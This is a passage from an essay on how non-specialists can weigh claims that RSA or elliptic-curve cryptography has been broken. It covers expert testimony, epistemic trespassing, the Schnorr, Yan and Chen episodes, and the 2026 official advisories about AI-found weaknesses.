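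A novice can judge experts partly by their arguments. A novice usually can't tell whether an argument is sound, but may notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that quick and fluent answers may show only debating skill. Cryptanalysts can sometimes answer with a computer-checked proof, which leaves little to judge. In August 2026 Bernstein (2026) reported that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry apparently had such a proof that the ratio of a recent quantum algorithm's cost to its chance of success is at least 2^(n/9), which is exponential. The algorithm is by Simon. A novice can't follow the proof, but can ask whether Simon's supporters have found an error in it or in the statement that the computer checked.

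A novice can also count the experts on each side, but experts add less evidence when their opinions aren't independent. The people who set factoring records are a small group who share software and often work together, so a statement signed by ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. Goldman notes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. Failed attacks on a system by two teams using different methods are better evidence of its security than a long list of signatures.

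Credentials and the opinions of other experts show that someone has mastered a field's existing methods, so they help in judging whether a claimed attack contains an elementary mistake. They are less useful for predicting who will find a new method. Krapivin was an undergraduate, and the researcher who directed the AI attack on HAWK was not an expert on lattices.

Experts' interests also affect how much weight their opinions deserve. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organizations but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The designer of a cryptographic system has a reason to call it safe, and a company that sells replacements has a reason to call it unsafe. Intelligence agencies may want foreign governments to keep using something they can break. An expert who speaks against their own interest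 is more convincing, as HAWK's designers were when they withdrew their system.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A layperson who can't predict an eclipse can still check an astronomer's prediction by looking up on the day. A cryptanalyst who claims to have an attack is easy to test in this way, because they can publish factors or recovered keys. But one who says that no practical attack exists can't be tested this way, because no single observation would show that the claim is true.

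Forecasts with dates are easier to check, and theorists have not been good at making them. In 2002, 79 people told Gasarch when they thought P versus NP would be resolved, and 17 of them chose a date before 2020. Michael Sipser had already lost an ounce of gold to Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, by betting that someone would solve the problem before the end of the twentieth century. Sipser then guessed 2025 but declined to bet again.

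## Confident claims from outside specialists

When two cryptanalysts disagree, a layperson at least knows that both have studied the problem. Many claims that RSA is no longer secure come instead from a physicist, an AI company or a famous cryptographer whom no colleague supports. Outsiders are sometimes right. Ernst Kani's theorem, which had nothing to do with cryptography, was the key to breaking SIKE. But most such claims fail, and the claimant's confidence is a poor guide to which ones will hold up.

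### When skill carries over to another field

Epistemic trespassing is when experts in one field judge questions in another field where they lack competence. Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) opens with the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Studies did not support the idea.

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser lacks one or both. Trespassing happens most easily on questions that need knowledge of two fields. Judging whether a small quantum computer could factor an RSA key, for example, requires understanding both quantum hardware and the classical methods it would speed up. Ballantyne objects only to outsiders holding confident opinions about the answers to such questions, not to their investigating them.

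Ballantyne thinks that trespassers who realize what they are doing should become less confident unless they have one of three defences. The other field may have nothing useful to offer, as with astrology. Their own evidence may settle the question by itself, or their skills may work just as well in the new field. Ballantyne thinks each of these defences is rarely available.

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how well skills carry over from one task to another. In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. In Brazil, children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper. Skills carry over best when the new task closely resembles the old one, or when people know that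 the two have the same underlying structure.

By that standard, a GPU programmer can reasonably expect to speed up the number field sieve, since the method already exists. A physicist who is good at designing quantum circuits has much less reason to trust their own estimate of how a factoring method will behave on 2048-bit numbers. Ballantyne compares such a person to a classical pianist who claims, without ever having studied jazz, to play it like Oscar Peterson, a claim that can only be tested by listening.

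Trespassers also tend to sound sure of themselves, because they often lack the knowledge they would need to notice their mistakes, so their confidence is weak evidence that they are right. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) argues that a good account of the problem must also cover people who don't acknowledge that they are trespassing. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient than Ballantyne about outsiders who have relevant skills and evidence, but add that such people must also know how and to whom to defer.

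### Schnorr's announcement in 2021

Claus Peter Schnorr was already an established cryptographer when he posted a paper about a faster factoring method at the beginning of March 2021. Kolkman (2021), in *Not the Encryption Apocalypse…Yet*, calls him a renowned mathematician, and cryptographers know him for a widely used signature scheme and his work on lattices. The paper's abstract ended with the sentence "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem."

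In a version revised in July, *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected*, Schnorr (2021) claimed that factoring a 400-bit number takes 4.2 billion arithmetic operations and an 800-bit number 84 billion. At a million operations a second, which is slow for a computer, the 800-bit number would take about a day. The number field sieve had needed about 900 core-years to factor RSA-240, which has 795 bits.

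Specialists were sceptical from the start. On 5 March the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the sentence about destroying RSA and replied, "It does not" (Schneier, *No, RSA Is Not Broken*, 2021). Stephen Weis, who would factor RSA-896 five years later, pointed out that if the claim were true, someone could practically demonstrate it on the RSA challenge numbers. *Did Schnorr Destroy RSA?* (Tsai, 2021) quotes him as adding that nobody had done so.

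The missing factors gave reason to doubt Schnorr's method but didn't show what was wrong with it. One of Schneier's readers noted that the standard sieve program has about 450,000 lines of code, so even a correct new method might take a while to demonstrate. Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist at the Dutch research institute CWI, therefore tested the method's central assumption directly. Like the sieves, Schnorr's method needs many useful relations between numbers, and it looks for them by solving lattice problems. Ducas's program found far fewer relations than Schnorr had calculated. Finding enough would require much larger lattices, which would probably make the method slower than the sieve.

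Readers were discussing these results on Schneier's blog by 15 March, so the test took two weeks at most. The idea was old, which helped. *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices* (Ducas, 2021) traces it to a 1991 paper by Schnorr, who claimed in 2009 that it could factor integers in polynomial time.

### RSA-2048 with 372 qubits

In late December 2022, Bao Yan and 23 colleagues in China posted *Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor*. Experts then expected Shor's algorithm to need about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to factor a 2048-bit number. Yan and colleagues estimated that 372 would be enough to challenge RSA-2048, fewer than the 433 in a machine IBM had just announced.

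The team had solid credentials in quantum computing. According to Scientific American's *Are Quantum Computers about to Break Online Privacy?*, its members included the physicist Guilu Long of Tsinghua University and Shijie Wei of the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. They had used ten qubits to factor the 48-bit number 261,980,999,226,229 into 15,538,213 × 16,860,433. That was the largest number factored with the help of a quantum computer at the time, but an ordinary laptop can find the smaller factor by trial division in a fraction of a second.

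The early reactions were mixed. Schneier (2023), in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer*, wrote on 3 January that the claim was "not obviously wrong", though he admitted that he did not understand most of the paper. The next day he said his gut feeling was that it would not break RSA. On 5 January he quoted Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, who called it "one of the most actively misleading quantum computing papers" he had seen in 25 years. Aaronson pointed to a crucial admission in the conclusion, where the authors said they did not know whether the quantum step made the method any faster. *Cargo Cult Redo* (2023) quotes his name for the mistake, "Cargo Cult Quantum Factoring", the belief that quantum methods can somehow gain the speed of Shor's algorithm without using any of its ideas. Discover magazine nevertheless wrote that the RSA numbers were "likely to fall like ten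 pins in the near future".

The mistake that mattered most was in the classical part. Yan and colleagues had combined a quantum optimization method with Schnorr's factoring method, and had accepted his estimate of how large the lattices needed to be. With one qubit for each dimension of the lattice, their formula gives

2 × 2048 / log₂ 2048 = 4096 / 11 ≈ 372.

The headline figure depended on an assumption that Ducas's experiments had contradicted almost two years earlier. In March 2023, Grebnev, Gavreev and colleagues pointed out in *Pitfalls of the sublinear QAOA-based factorization algorithm* that nobody had worked out, in theory or by experiment, how large the lattices must be as the numbers grow. The team behind the figure had deferred to a cryptographer on a point where most of his colleagues disagreed with him, which is the danger that Levy and Varley describe.

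In July 2023, Khattar and Yosri tested the method of Yan and colleagues in *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"*. They replaced the quantum step with an exhaustive search, which does everything a perfect quantum optimizer could do at that point. The method then factored a 70-bit number but failed at 80 bits and at every larger size they tried, up to 128. When they simulated the quantum step as Yan and colleagues had described it, the method failed at 63 bits. Aboumrad, Widdows and Kaushik (2023) give a mathematical reason in *Quantum and Classical Combinatorial Optimizations Applied to Lattice-Based Factorization*. The method needs numbers that split entirely into small primes, and these become exponentially rarer as the numbers get longer.

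### Chen's lattice algorithm

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of a problem called learning with errors (Chen, 2024). The task is to find secret numbers, such as x and y in 3x + 5y = 9 modulo 17, from equations whose right-hand sides contain small errors. Real systems use hundreds of unknowns. Most of the encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers depend on problems of this kind. Chen was working in his own field, and had published quantum algorithms for related lattice problems with Liu and Zhandry at a leading cryptography conference in 2022.

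Chen also claimed that the algorithm could estimate the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. Previous polynomial-time methods guaranteed only an exponentially large factor. The algorithm would not have broken the main lattice systems, but it would have left them vulnerable to any further improvement.

Experts took the claim seriously. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called it "a serious effort by a serious researcher" and reported that none of the specialists he asked was ready to give a verdict. *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, a public log kept by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, tracked what the result would mean if it were correct. Smart concluded on 15 April that the result did not cover the two main new standards, and two days later that it would not apply to several other systems. Omri Shmueli raised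 an objection to the proof, but Chen replied that the objection was not a problem.

Schneier (2024) observed in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* that nobody could test the algorithm by running it, because no suitable quantum computer existed. So specialists had to read the proof line by line. On 17 April, The Quantum Insider's *Scientist Says New Quantum Algorithm Can Crack Key PQC Method* (2024) suggested that the world might have entered "Post-Post-Quantum Cryptology". The next day, eight days after the announcement, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. Chen wrote that he didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the main claim.

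| | Schnorr, 2021 | Yan and colleagues, 2022 | Chen, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Eminent cryptographer, alone | Mostly quantum specialists | Specialist in the field |
| Claim | An 800-bit number in 84 billion operations | 372 qubits enough to challenge RSA-2048 | Fast quantum algorithm for some lattice problems |
| First reaction | Sceptical | Mixed, then hostile | Serious and undecided |
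| What settled it | Experiments by Ducas | Experiments by Khattar and Yosri | An error in the proof |
| Time taken | At most 14 days | About 7 months | 8 days |

An author's standing should affect how likely a reader initially thinks a claim is to be right. Someone might give a claim like Chen's a 20% chance, compared with 1% for a typical announcement that RSA is dead. If specialists have a 50% chance of finding an error within a week when there is one, a week in which they find none raises the 20% to 33%. If someone then finds an error that the author can't repair, the probability falls close to zero, whoever the author is. In 2016, Peter Shor and Lior Eldar announced a quantum algorithm for a lattice problem. According to one of Aaronson's readers, it seemed plausible for about a day before Oded Regev found the mistake.

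### The challenge-number test

Someone who can factor large numbers can prove it without revealing the method, by publishing the factors of a number that nobody had factored. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Schneier wrote in 2023 that cryptographers hear of "breakthroughs" from outsiders several times a year, and that the RSA Factoring Challenge was created to make such people prove their claims.

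Suppose 1 in 100 claims to have broken RSA is true, and 9 out of 10 people with a true claim would publish factors. Out of 100,000 claims, 1,000 are true, and 900 of those come with factors. The other 100 true claims come without factors, as do the 99,000 false ones. A claim without factors therefore has a 100 in 99,100 chance of being true, or about 1 in 1,000. If a respected specialist's claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, the absence of factors lowers that chance to 2.4%.

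The result depends on how many people with a real attack would publish factors. If only half would, silence lowers the chance that a claimed attack is real from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200. If only one in ten would, the chance falls only to about 1 in 111. Silence is therefore strong evidence that a professor who wants recognition has no real attack, but weak evidence that an intelligence agency has none. The evidence becomes stronger with time, because a claimant may need months to write the software but hardly ever needs ten years.

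The factors of a 2048-bit number prove nothing if the claimant made the number, since anyone can multiply two primes and then pretend to have found them. RSA Laboratories said that it generated its challenge numbers on a computer without a network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, but the smallest ones still open could be factored without a new method. According to *Is RSA broken?*, RSA-280 is only about 2.4 times harder than RSA-896, so someone who had factored it might just have spent about 72 GPU-years running the sieve. RSA-1536 is about three million times harder than RSA-896 and would take some 90 million GPU-years with the sieve. Its factors would therefore be excellent evidence of a new method, and nobody would have to attack a 2048-bit number.

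Elliptic curves allow an even cleaner test than RSA numbers, whose factors could have been known to whoever multiplied the primes. Anyone can use a hash function to turn a public text, such as tomorrow's newspaper headlines, into a point on the curve whose discrete logarithm nobody knows beforehand.

### Honest claims that factors cannot prove

Some correct and important claims would fail this test:

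- **Asymptotic results.** The inventor of a factoring algorithm that takes b¹² steps couldn't use it to break any challenge number that the sieve can't.
- **Quantum algorithms.** Shor could not factor anything in 1994, because he had no quantum computer. The quantum attack on lattice systems that Anthropic published in November 2026 is both asymptotic and quantum, so nobody could have demonstrated it either.
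- **Attacks on rare keys.** A single challenge number would almost always miss these.
- **Attacks that don't factor.** Someone who can forge signatures or decrypt messages without learning the primes could prove it on something that a sceptic chose.
- **Attacks that cost too much to run.** A method that breaks a 2048-bit key in 2⁹⁵ steps would be over four million times faster than the sieve, but still too expensive for almost anyone to carry out.

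The lack of factors is not evidence against these claims, as long as the claimants say clearly which kind they are making. Schnorr's figures described a practical attack, so it was fair to test his claim by asking for factors.

People who can't attack a full-sized key often demonstrate their method on small numbers. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Possible New Result in Quantum Factorization*, gave an example from March 2026, a proposed quantum factoring method called the "JVG algorithm". The largest number it was tested on was 1363, or 29 × 47. It also relied on a classical computation that takes exponential time, so it could not work on large numbers. Another reader, commenting on Aaronson's *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*, said that bad factoring papers often fit a curve to results for tiny numbers and extend it to enormous ones. Almost every method looks fast on a four-digit number,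 so a small test is useful only if it covers a range of sizes and the work grows more slowly than it does for the best existing method.

### How much to defer

Two works from 2017 differ greatly on how far people should trust their own judgment when it conflicts with that of specialists. Both apply to people who believe they have broken RSA and to people who hear such claims.

Gregory Lewis's essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* distinguishes how a question looks to a person from what that person should believe after considering everyone else's views. A modest person can keep working on an unpopular idea and tell others why it seems right, but should bet and make decisions using roughly the view of the best-informed people, counting their own opinion as one among many. If several people have equally good thermometers, none of them should favour a reading just because it came from their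 own.

In the book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this gives groups of experts too much credit. An ordinary investor can't expect to spot an overpriced share, he says, because anyone who could would profit by selling it. In many other areas, people who notice a mistake gain nothing by correcting it, so visible mistakes can persist. When standard light boxes failed to relieve his wife's winter depression, Yudkowsky filled their home with far more lamps. He could find no study of such a treatment, but he took that as a sign that nobody had a reason to run one, not that the treatment would fail. He still expects a careful person to improve on the knowledge of a whole field once or twice in a lifetime at most, but to be able to choose sides between disagreeing experts much more often.

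Modesty supports less confidence that factoring is hard than people might expect. Nearly a third of the experts in Gasarch's last poll thought that factoring was in P, so someone who follows Lewis should assign about that probability to the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm, even if they feel sure that factoring is hard. They should think it much less likely that a new announcement of a practical attack is correct, because specialists have almost unanimously rejected such announcements.

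Yudkowsky's approach is to ask who would gain from finding a better method. Publicly breaking RSA would make someone famous, which is reason enough for an outsider to assume that others have already tried the obvious ideas. But there is less incentive to undertake long searches that will probably fail, and few people can combine ideas from fields that are rarely studied together, as the attack on SIKE did. Someone with unusual knowledge therefore has good reason to look for an attack, but not to believe they have found one before running it.

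The two approaches conflict most over claimed algorithms that nobody can test by running them. Suppose an amateur has written a proof that factoring takes polynomial time, with an enormous exponent, and feels 90% sure of it. If only 1 such proof in 100 is correct, Lewis would tell the author to lower that confidence to about 1%. Yudkowsky could reply that the author knows much more about the proof than this success rate, and that a rule which treats careful and careless people alike will hold the careful ones back. The reply has some force, but careless authors also think they are careful, and Chen, who was far more careful than most, still missed an error that others found in only eight days.

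So the author should look for information that doesn't depend on their opinion of themselves. Ballantyne suggests working with someone from the other field, whose agreement makes an outsider's view more reasonable. An author can also translate the proof into Lean, which checks the steps the same way no matter who wrote them. After that, the choice between 1% and 90% matters much less.

### AI systems as outside specialists

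In July 2021, while people were still arguing about Schnorr's paper, Qian Hong wrote in a Lean discussion group that he hoped formal tools would eventually be able to check papers like it. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were supplying such checks with their own discoveries. Four of the AI results already described came with Lean proofs, and all four are correct: the Unique Games Conjecture, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Riemann hypothesis and the irreducibility of random polynomials. By Laplace's rule, the next such result has a 5/6 probability of being correct, compared with 1/118 for the next entry on Woeginger's list of claims about P and NP.

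Even 83% is probably too low, because the evidence for a checked proof comes mainly from the check, not the author's record. Suppose that only 1 claim in 100 is correct before checking. Suppose also that half the correct claims come with a Lean proof of the right statement, and that 1 in 10,000 wrong claims appears to because reviewers missed a misleading definition. The likelihood ratio is then 5,000, which raises the chance that a claim with such a proof is correct from 1% to 98%. The same calculation applies when the author is unknown.

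AI systems are odd outsiders because a large model has usually been trained on papers from many fields. It is therefore less likely than a human trespasser to lack the other field's published evidence, which may be why Claude needed no lattice expert to direct its attack on HAWK. These systems have also now done work in several fields, unlike Ballantyne's pianist, who had never performed any jazz.

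AI-generated theorems have a good record, but chatbots' unchecked opinions deserve much less weight. One of Aaronson's readers asked Google's chatbot Gemini about the JVG algorithm. Gemini called the method completely flawed and cited Aaronson's post. The answer was right, but it added almost nothing to the post because it was not an independent judgment. Chatbots also make it easy for anyone to write a paper in fluent technical language, so a polished but unchecked claim may be weaker evidence than it was in 2021.

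Factors or a formal proof would be enough to check many claims about RSA, but not all. When the number field sieve was new, it had no proven running time and had not set a record for factoring integers of no special form. An AI system could likewise find an attack that seems to work on small keys and then estimate, without a proof, how much computation it would need on large ones. Specialists would have to repeat the experiments and examine the estimate, as they did with the claims by Schnorr and by Yan and colleagues.

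According to Recht, on 29 November 2026 Elon Musk endorsed a rumour that an AI company had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Musk is not a cryptographer, and nobody had published factors or a theorem to support the rumour. The year's results made it more plausible that an AI system could find such an attack, but Musk's endorsement was very weak evidence that one had.

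## Warnings whose evidence is withheld

On 2 December 2026, three days after Musk endorsed the rumour about RSA, US government agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography in use. The agencies named no algorithm and published no evidence. Outsiders have to judge such an announcement by the credibility of the people who made it, because it gives them no factors to multiply and no proof to run through a proof checker.

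Bayes' rule also applies to testimony. The likelihood ratio of a statement depends first on what the speakers could know. Someone who has seen the discovery can report a fact, while someone who has read only the announcement can only interpret it carefully. The ratio also depends on what the speakers would lose from a false alarm, because people who would lose money or a reputation are less likely to raise one than people who would gain attention. More speakers add evidence only if they have their own sources, as in Goldman's rule for experts who agree. Actions can be more informative than words, since replacing a company's cryptography costs far more than endorsing a press release.

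Testimony supports only the claim that the speaker made. In late 2026, readers had to separate official statements from the inferences that named experts drew from them, and both from rumours. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributes to the NSA a claim that it had not made. The article itself adds that no AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that could crack a standard like RSA.

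### Aaronson's posts in November

Much of the early talk seems to come from a post by Scott Aaronson on 25 November, two days after the proofs that VP ≠ VNP. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicting that some of their algorithms would "break currently deployed cryptosystems". Many people mistook this prediction for a report that the labs had already broken something.

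Two days later Aaronson published *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), an imaginary telephone conversation with a financial journalist. He wrote that he had "specific information" about a theoretical breakthrough that the labs would soon release and that would put no deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard "endless rumors" about discoveries that would be dangerous if real, but he had no specific information about those. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about mathematics at the labs had often been correct, and because he thought it would be astonishing luck if every current system survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed. Readers could weigh the second reason without trusting Aaronson, because it isn't testimony.

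The part that Aaronson said he knew was soon confirmed, when Anthropic published its quantum attack on lattice systems on 30 November. The attack is far too slow to use. Suppose a reader had given even odds that Aaronson had real information. Suppose the reader also thought such a result had an 80% chance of appearing within days if he did, and a 5% chance if he didn't. The likelihood ratio is 16, so after the publication the reader should have been 94% sure that he did. But the publication hardly supports the more alarming rumours, whose origin Aaronson said he couldn't trace.

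Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers briefed on the lattice paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it by the day he posted. Once the title became public, anyone could hash it and check that the result matched. However, Michael DeBono recovered the title early by having the AI models Gemini and Fable guess plausible titles and comparing their hashes with the one posted. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it. A company could use the same method to prove later that it had written a paper on a secret attack by a certain date, though a hash can't show that the attack works.

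Aaronson's critics thought he should have kept quiet. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he reports that the *Financial Times* had called one of his posts "very annoying" and that hundreds of people on social media had called him a rumour-monger or worse. On 1 December Recht complained of "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI companies cracking encryption. Aaronson replied that he had only refused to lie when his blog's readers asked him directly. The critics had a point, since many readers did not distinguish his information from the rumours. But the next day's official announcements showed that he had been right not to dismiss the rumours entirely.

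### The official statements of December

In a press release of 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, which include systems for classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affected the security of some existing systems. It considered these findings, together with quantum computers, a "significant threat".

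On the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a calmer joint statement for a wider audience. After consulting the companies, the three saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Read strictly, this rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The two texts are compatible, but they give very different impressions when read separately.

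Eight technology companies also supported the government's advice that day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their statement is much weaker evidence than eight separate warnings would be. Its language closely follows the NSA's, as Tangermann noticed, and companies that already favoured post-quantum cryptography could have signed it without knowing anything about the discoveries. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer who spoke to Paoletto, was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare".

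The British response did not independently confirm the American advisory either. According to Hurst, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre read the advisory and referred organisations to the timetable the centre had published in 2025, which gives them until 1 January 2031 to finish the most important work. The centre still recommended a measured approach for most users.

On 3 December NIST published its own short statement. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that NIST remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised to retire the older ones faster. NIST called the older standards "quantum-vulnerable" but did not say which of them the discoveries affected. Soghoian also points out that NIST's stated confidence appears to concern the published lattice research, not the private disclosures.

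The most informative statement came on 5 December from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had made the discoveries. They wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these were the discoveries the government had mentioned. The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", unlike faults such as the bad random number generators of 2012. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies recommended moving to the post-quantum standards because those rest on different mathematics. That advice makes sense only if the weaknesses are in systems that the new standards replace, and the main such systems are based on factoring or discrete logarithms. But the companies didn't say which of these problems is affected, how much easier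 it has become or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

Reuters reported a day later that the NSA was considering strict controls on this kind of research. In The Jerusalem Post's version of the story, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two anonymous sources said that the agency might require security clearances and a first look at significant findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October. Soghoian cites the same report but writes that the NSA had "shut down" the research, which is a stronger claim than Reuters made. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that by 7 December, companies and independent experts were arguing that such controls would harm national security.

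### How much the official statements prove

Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found, and the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, can check it. The companies and the NSA also had reasons to exaggerate. AI companies benefit when people think their models are powerful. The NSA already wanted its operators to move to post-quantum algorithms, and one of its deadlines fell on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). In June the president had also ordered a faster transition, so an urgent reminder in December would have been unsurprising even without a discovery.

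It is harder to explain why the agencies would mention a discovery that did not exist, since the companies or any specialist who had been briefed could have contradicted them. Suppose that on 1 December someone thought there was a 10% chance that AI companies had found a new mathematical weakness in widely used public-key cryptography. The agencies might have had a 40% chance of making their announcement if the companies had found one, and a 2% chance if they hadn't, allowing for exaggeration or a misunderstanding. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which raises the chance of a discovery from 10% to 69%.

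The statement of 5 December was not independent of the first announcement, because the companies had supplied the agencies' information and had consulted the government closely about what to disclose. But a misunderstanding by officials could no longer explain the first announcement once the discoverers themselves had described the weaknesses as mathematical. If we assign that a further likelihood ratio of 10, the chance rises to about 96%. The inputs are invented, but only rather extreme ones would leave much doubt that the companies found something.

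This 96% is not the probability that anyone can break a key in use. The same officials and companies denied any immediate threat. Their denial deserves less weight than their admission, because people who want to prevent a panic might deny a threat whether or not there was one. If the probability of a denial was 50% if there were a practical attack and 95% otherwise, the denial roughly halves the odds of such an attack. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, also urged calm. According to Soghoian, Joyce thought that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the matter was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

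The companies' actions are consistent with their warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Reuters reports that Google and Mozilla have also sped up their plans. This is expensive, and a company that had made up a threat for publicity would have little reason to do it. It is better evidence that the companies expect a practical attack than that one already exists, because they may simply expect AI to find better attacks soon.

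*A Statement on Replacing Ed25519, and on Quantum-Secure polyproto* (bitfl0wer, 2026) reports that Google is also moving to phase out P-256 certificates for certificate authorities in Chrome by March 2027. (Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites.) Google may know something about this curve that it can't disclose, or its engineers may have been as cautious as anyone else who had read the advisory. polyproto, the small software project for which bitfl0wer writes, decided to keep its elliptic-curve signatures until somebody proves them insecure. The project had no private information, so its decision is not evidence that the curves are safe.

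### Three readings of the advisory

With the press release, the NSA published a technical advisory on what operators should do. Outside experts searched it for hints about which algorithms the discoveries affect. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, and Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who writes SMBlog, worked from the public text. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing.

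| Expert | Conclusion | Basis | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valsorda | 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might be fine for now | A list of algorithms to look for, which covers those curves but not RSA | Older NSA rules already excluded the curves and allowed RSA |
| Bellovin | Some curves are too weak, and there is no sign of progress on factoring | RSA keys of at least 3072 bits remain acceptable | Progress on factoring could leave keys of that size safe |
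| Prince | People should assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected | A private briefing | It may be cautious advice, not a report about both |

The NSA told operators to record which algorithms their systems use and to check particularly for some that it doesn't approve. Its examples, which Valsorda calls "the most telling bit", include "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521" and EdDSA, a signature scheme normally used with Curve25519. Together these cover the two 256-bit curves that protect most older connections. RSA is not among the examples, and elsewhere in the advisory the NSA accepts 3072-bit RSA or P-384 for new root keys, on which all other keys in a system depend. Valsorda also infers that an attacker would not need a quantum computer, because the NSA described the discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing".

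Hurst generally trusts Valsorda's judgment but drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA had specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits in earlier guidance, so Hurst would have expected to see them in the new advisory with or without a new attack. The list's wording supports him, because the NSA introduces its examples as algorithms "not approved in CNSA 2.0 or CNSA 1.0", its existing sets of rules. Suppose the probability that the NSA would write such a list was 90% if the discoveries concerned 256-bit curves and 70% if they didn't. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3, which would raise a credence of 40% to 46%.

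Another of Valsorda's clues is harder to attribute to the old rules. The NSA now permits operators to combine Curve25519 with the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM, although it previously advised against such hybrids. He takes this as a sign of great urgency, because that hybrid is the most widely available post-quantum option. The permission doesn't show whether the NSA still trusts Curve25519, since the hybrid protects a connection as long as either component is secure.

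Bellovin largely accepts Valsorda's reading. Since RSA is still acceptable, Bellovin also infers that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, or perhaps that they have proved it to be inherently hard. The second possibility is much less likely to begin with, because a proof that factoring lies outside polynomial time would also settle P versus NP, and specialists knew of no promising approach to that question. The NSA's advice doesn't help to distinguish the two, because the agency would recommend RSA in either case.

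The NSA's advice to its own operators to rely on 3072-bit RSA is good evidence that the agency knows of no practical attack on keys of that size, but much weaker evidence that nobody has made progress. If the NSA would give this advice with a probability of 5% if it knew of such an attack and 80% if it didn't, the advice has a likelihood ratio of 1/16 for the hypothesis that it knows of one. A credence of 10% would fall to 0.7%. But an improvement that let factoring be done with a thousand times less computation would reduce the security of a 3072-bit key by only ten bits, and the NSA could reasonably keep such keys as a temporary solution.

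Prince disagrees with Valsorda and Bellovin about RSA, but he was answering a different question. Soghoian reports that Prince called the matter serious and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected. He may have learned in the briefing that both are affected. He may also have thought that customers who must replace both anyway shouldn't waste time deciding which is safer. The NSA asks operators to find all "quantum-vulnerable" cryptography, which includes both. Prince probably knew more than Valsorda and Bellovin but was less free to explain his reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of his advice reflects knowledge rather than caution.

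Some rumours were more specific than any of these readings. Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier added a note to a post of 3 December saying a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken. Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They call a system broken if any attack on it takes less work than the system was supposed to require. By this standard, a 2011 attack broke the cipher AES-128 because it takes about 2¹²⁶ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but the cipher is still safe to use. Schneier's reputation makes it likely that he reported his source faithfully, but readers can't tell from it whether the source had seen the discovery or had only read Valsorda's post from the day before, in which case the rumour adds no evidence beyond that post.

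On the same day, the experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. There was no public evidence, but there would also have been none if a company had been keeping a practical attack secret.

### What earlier secrets looked like from outside

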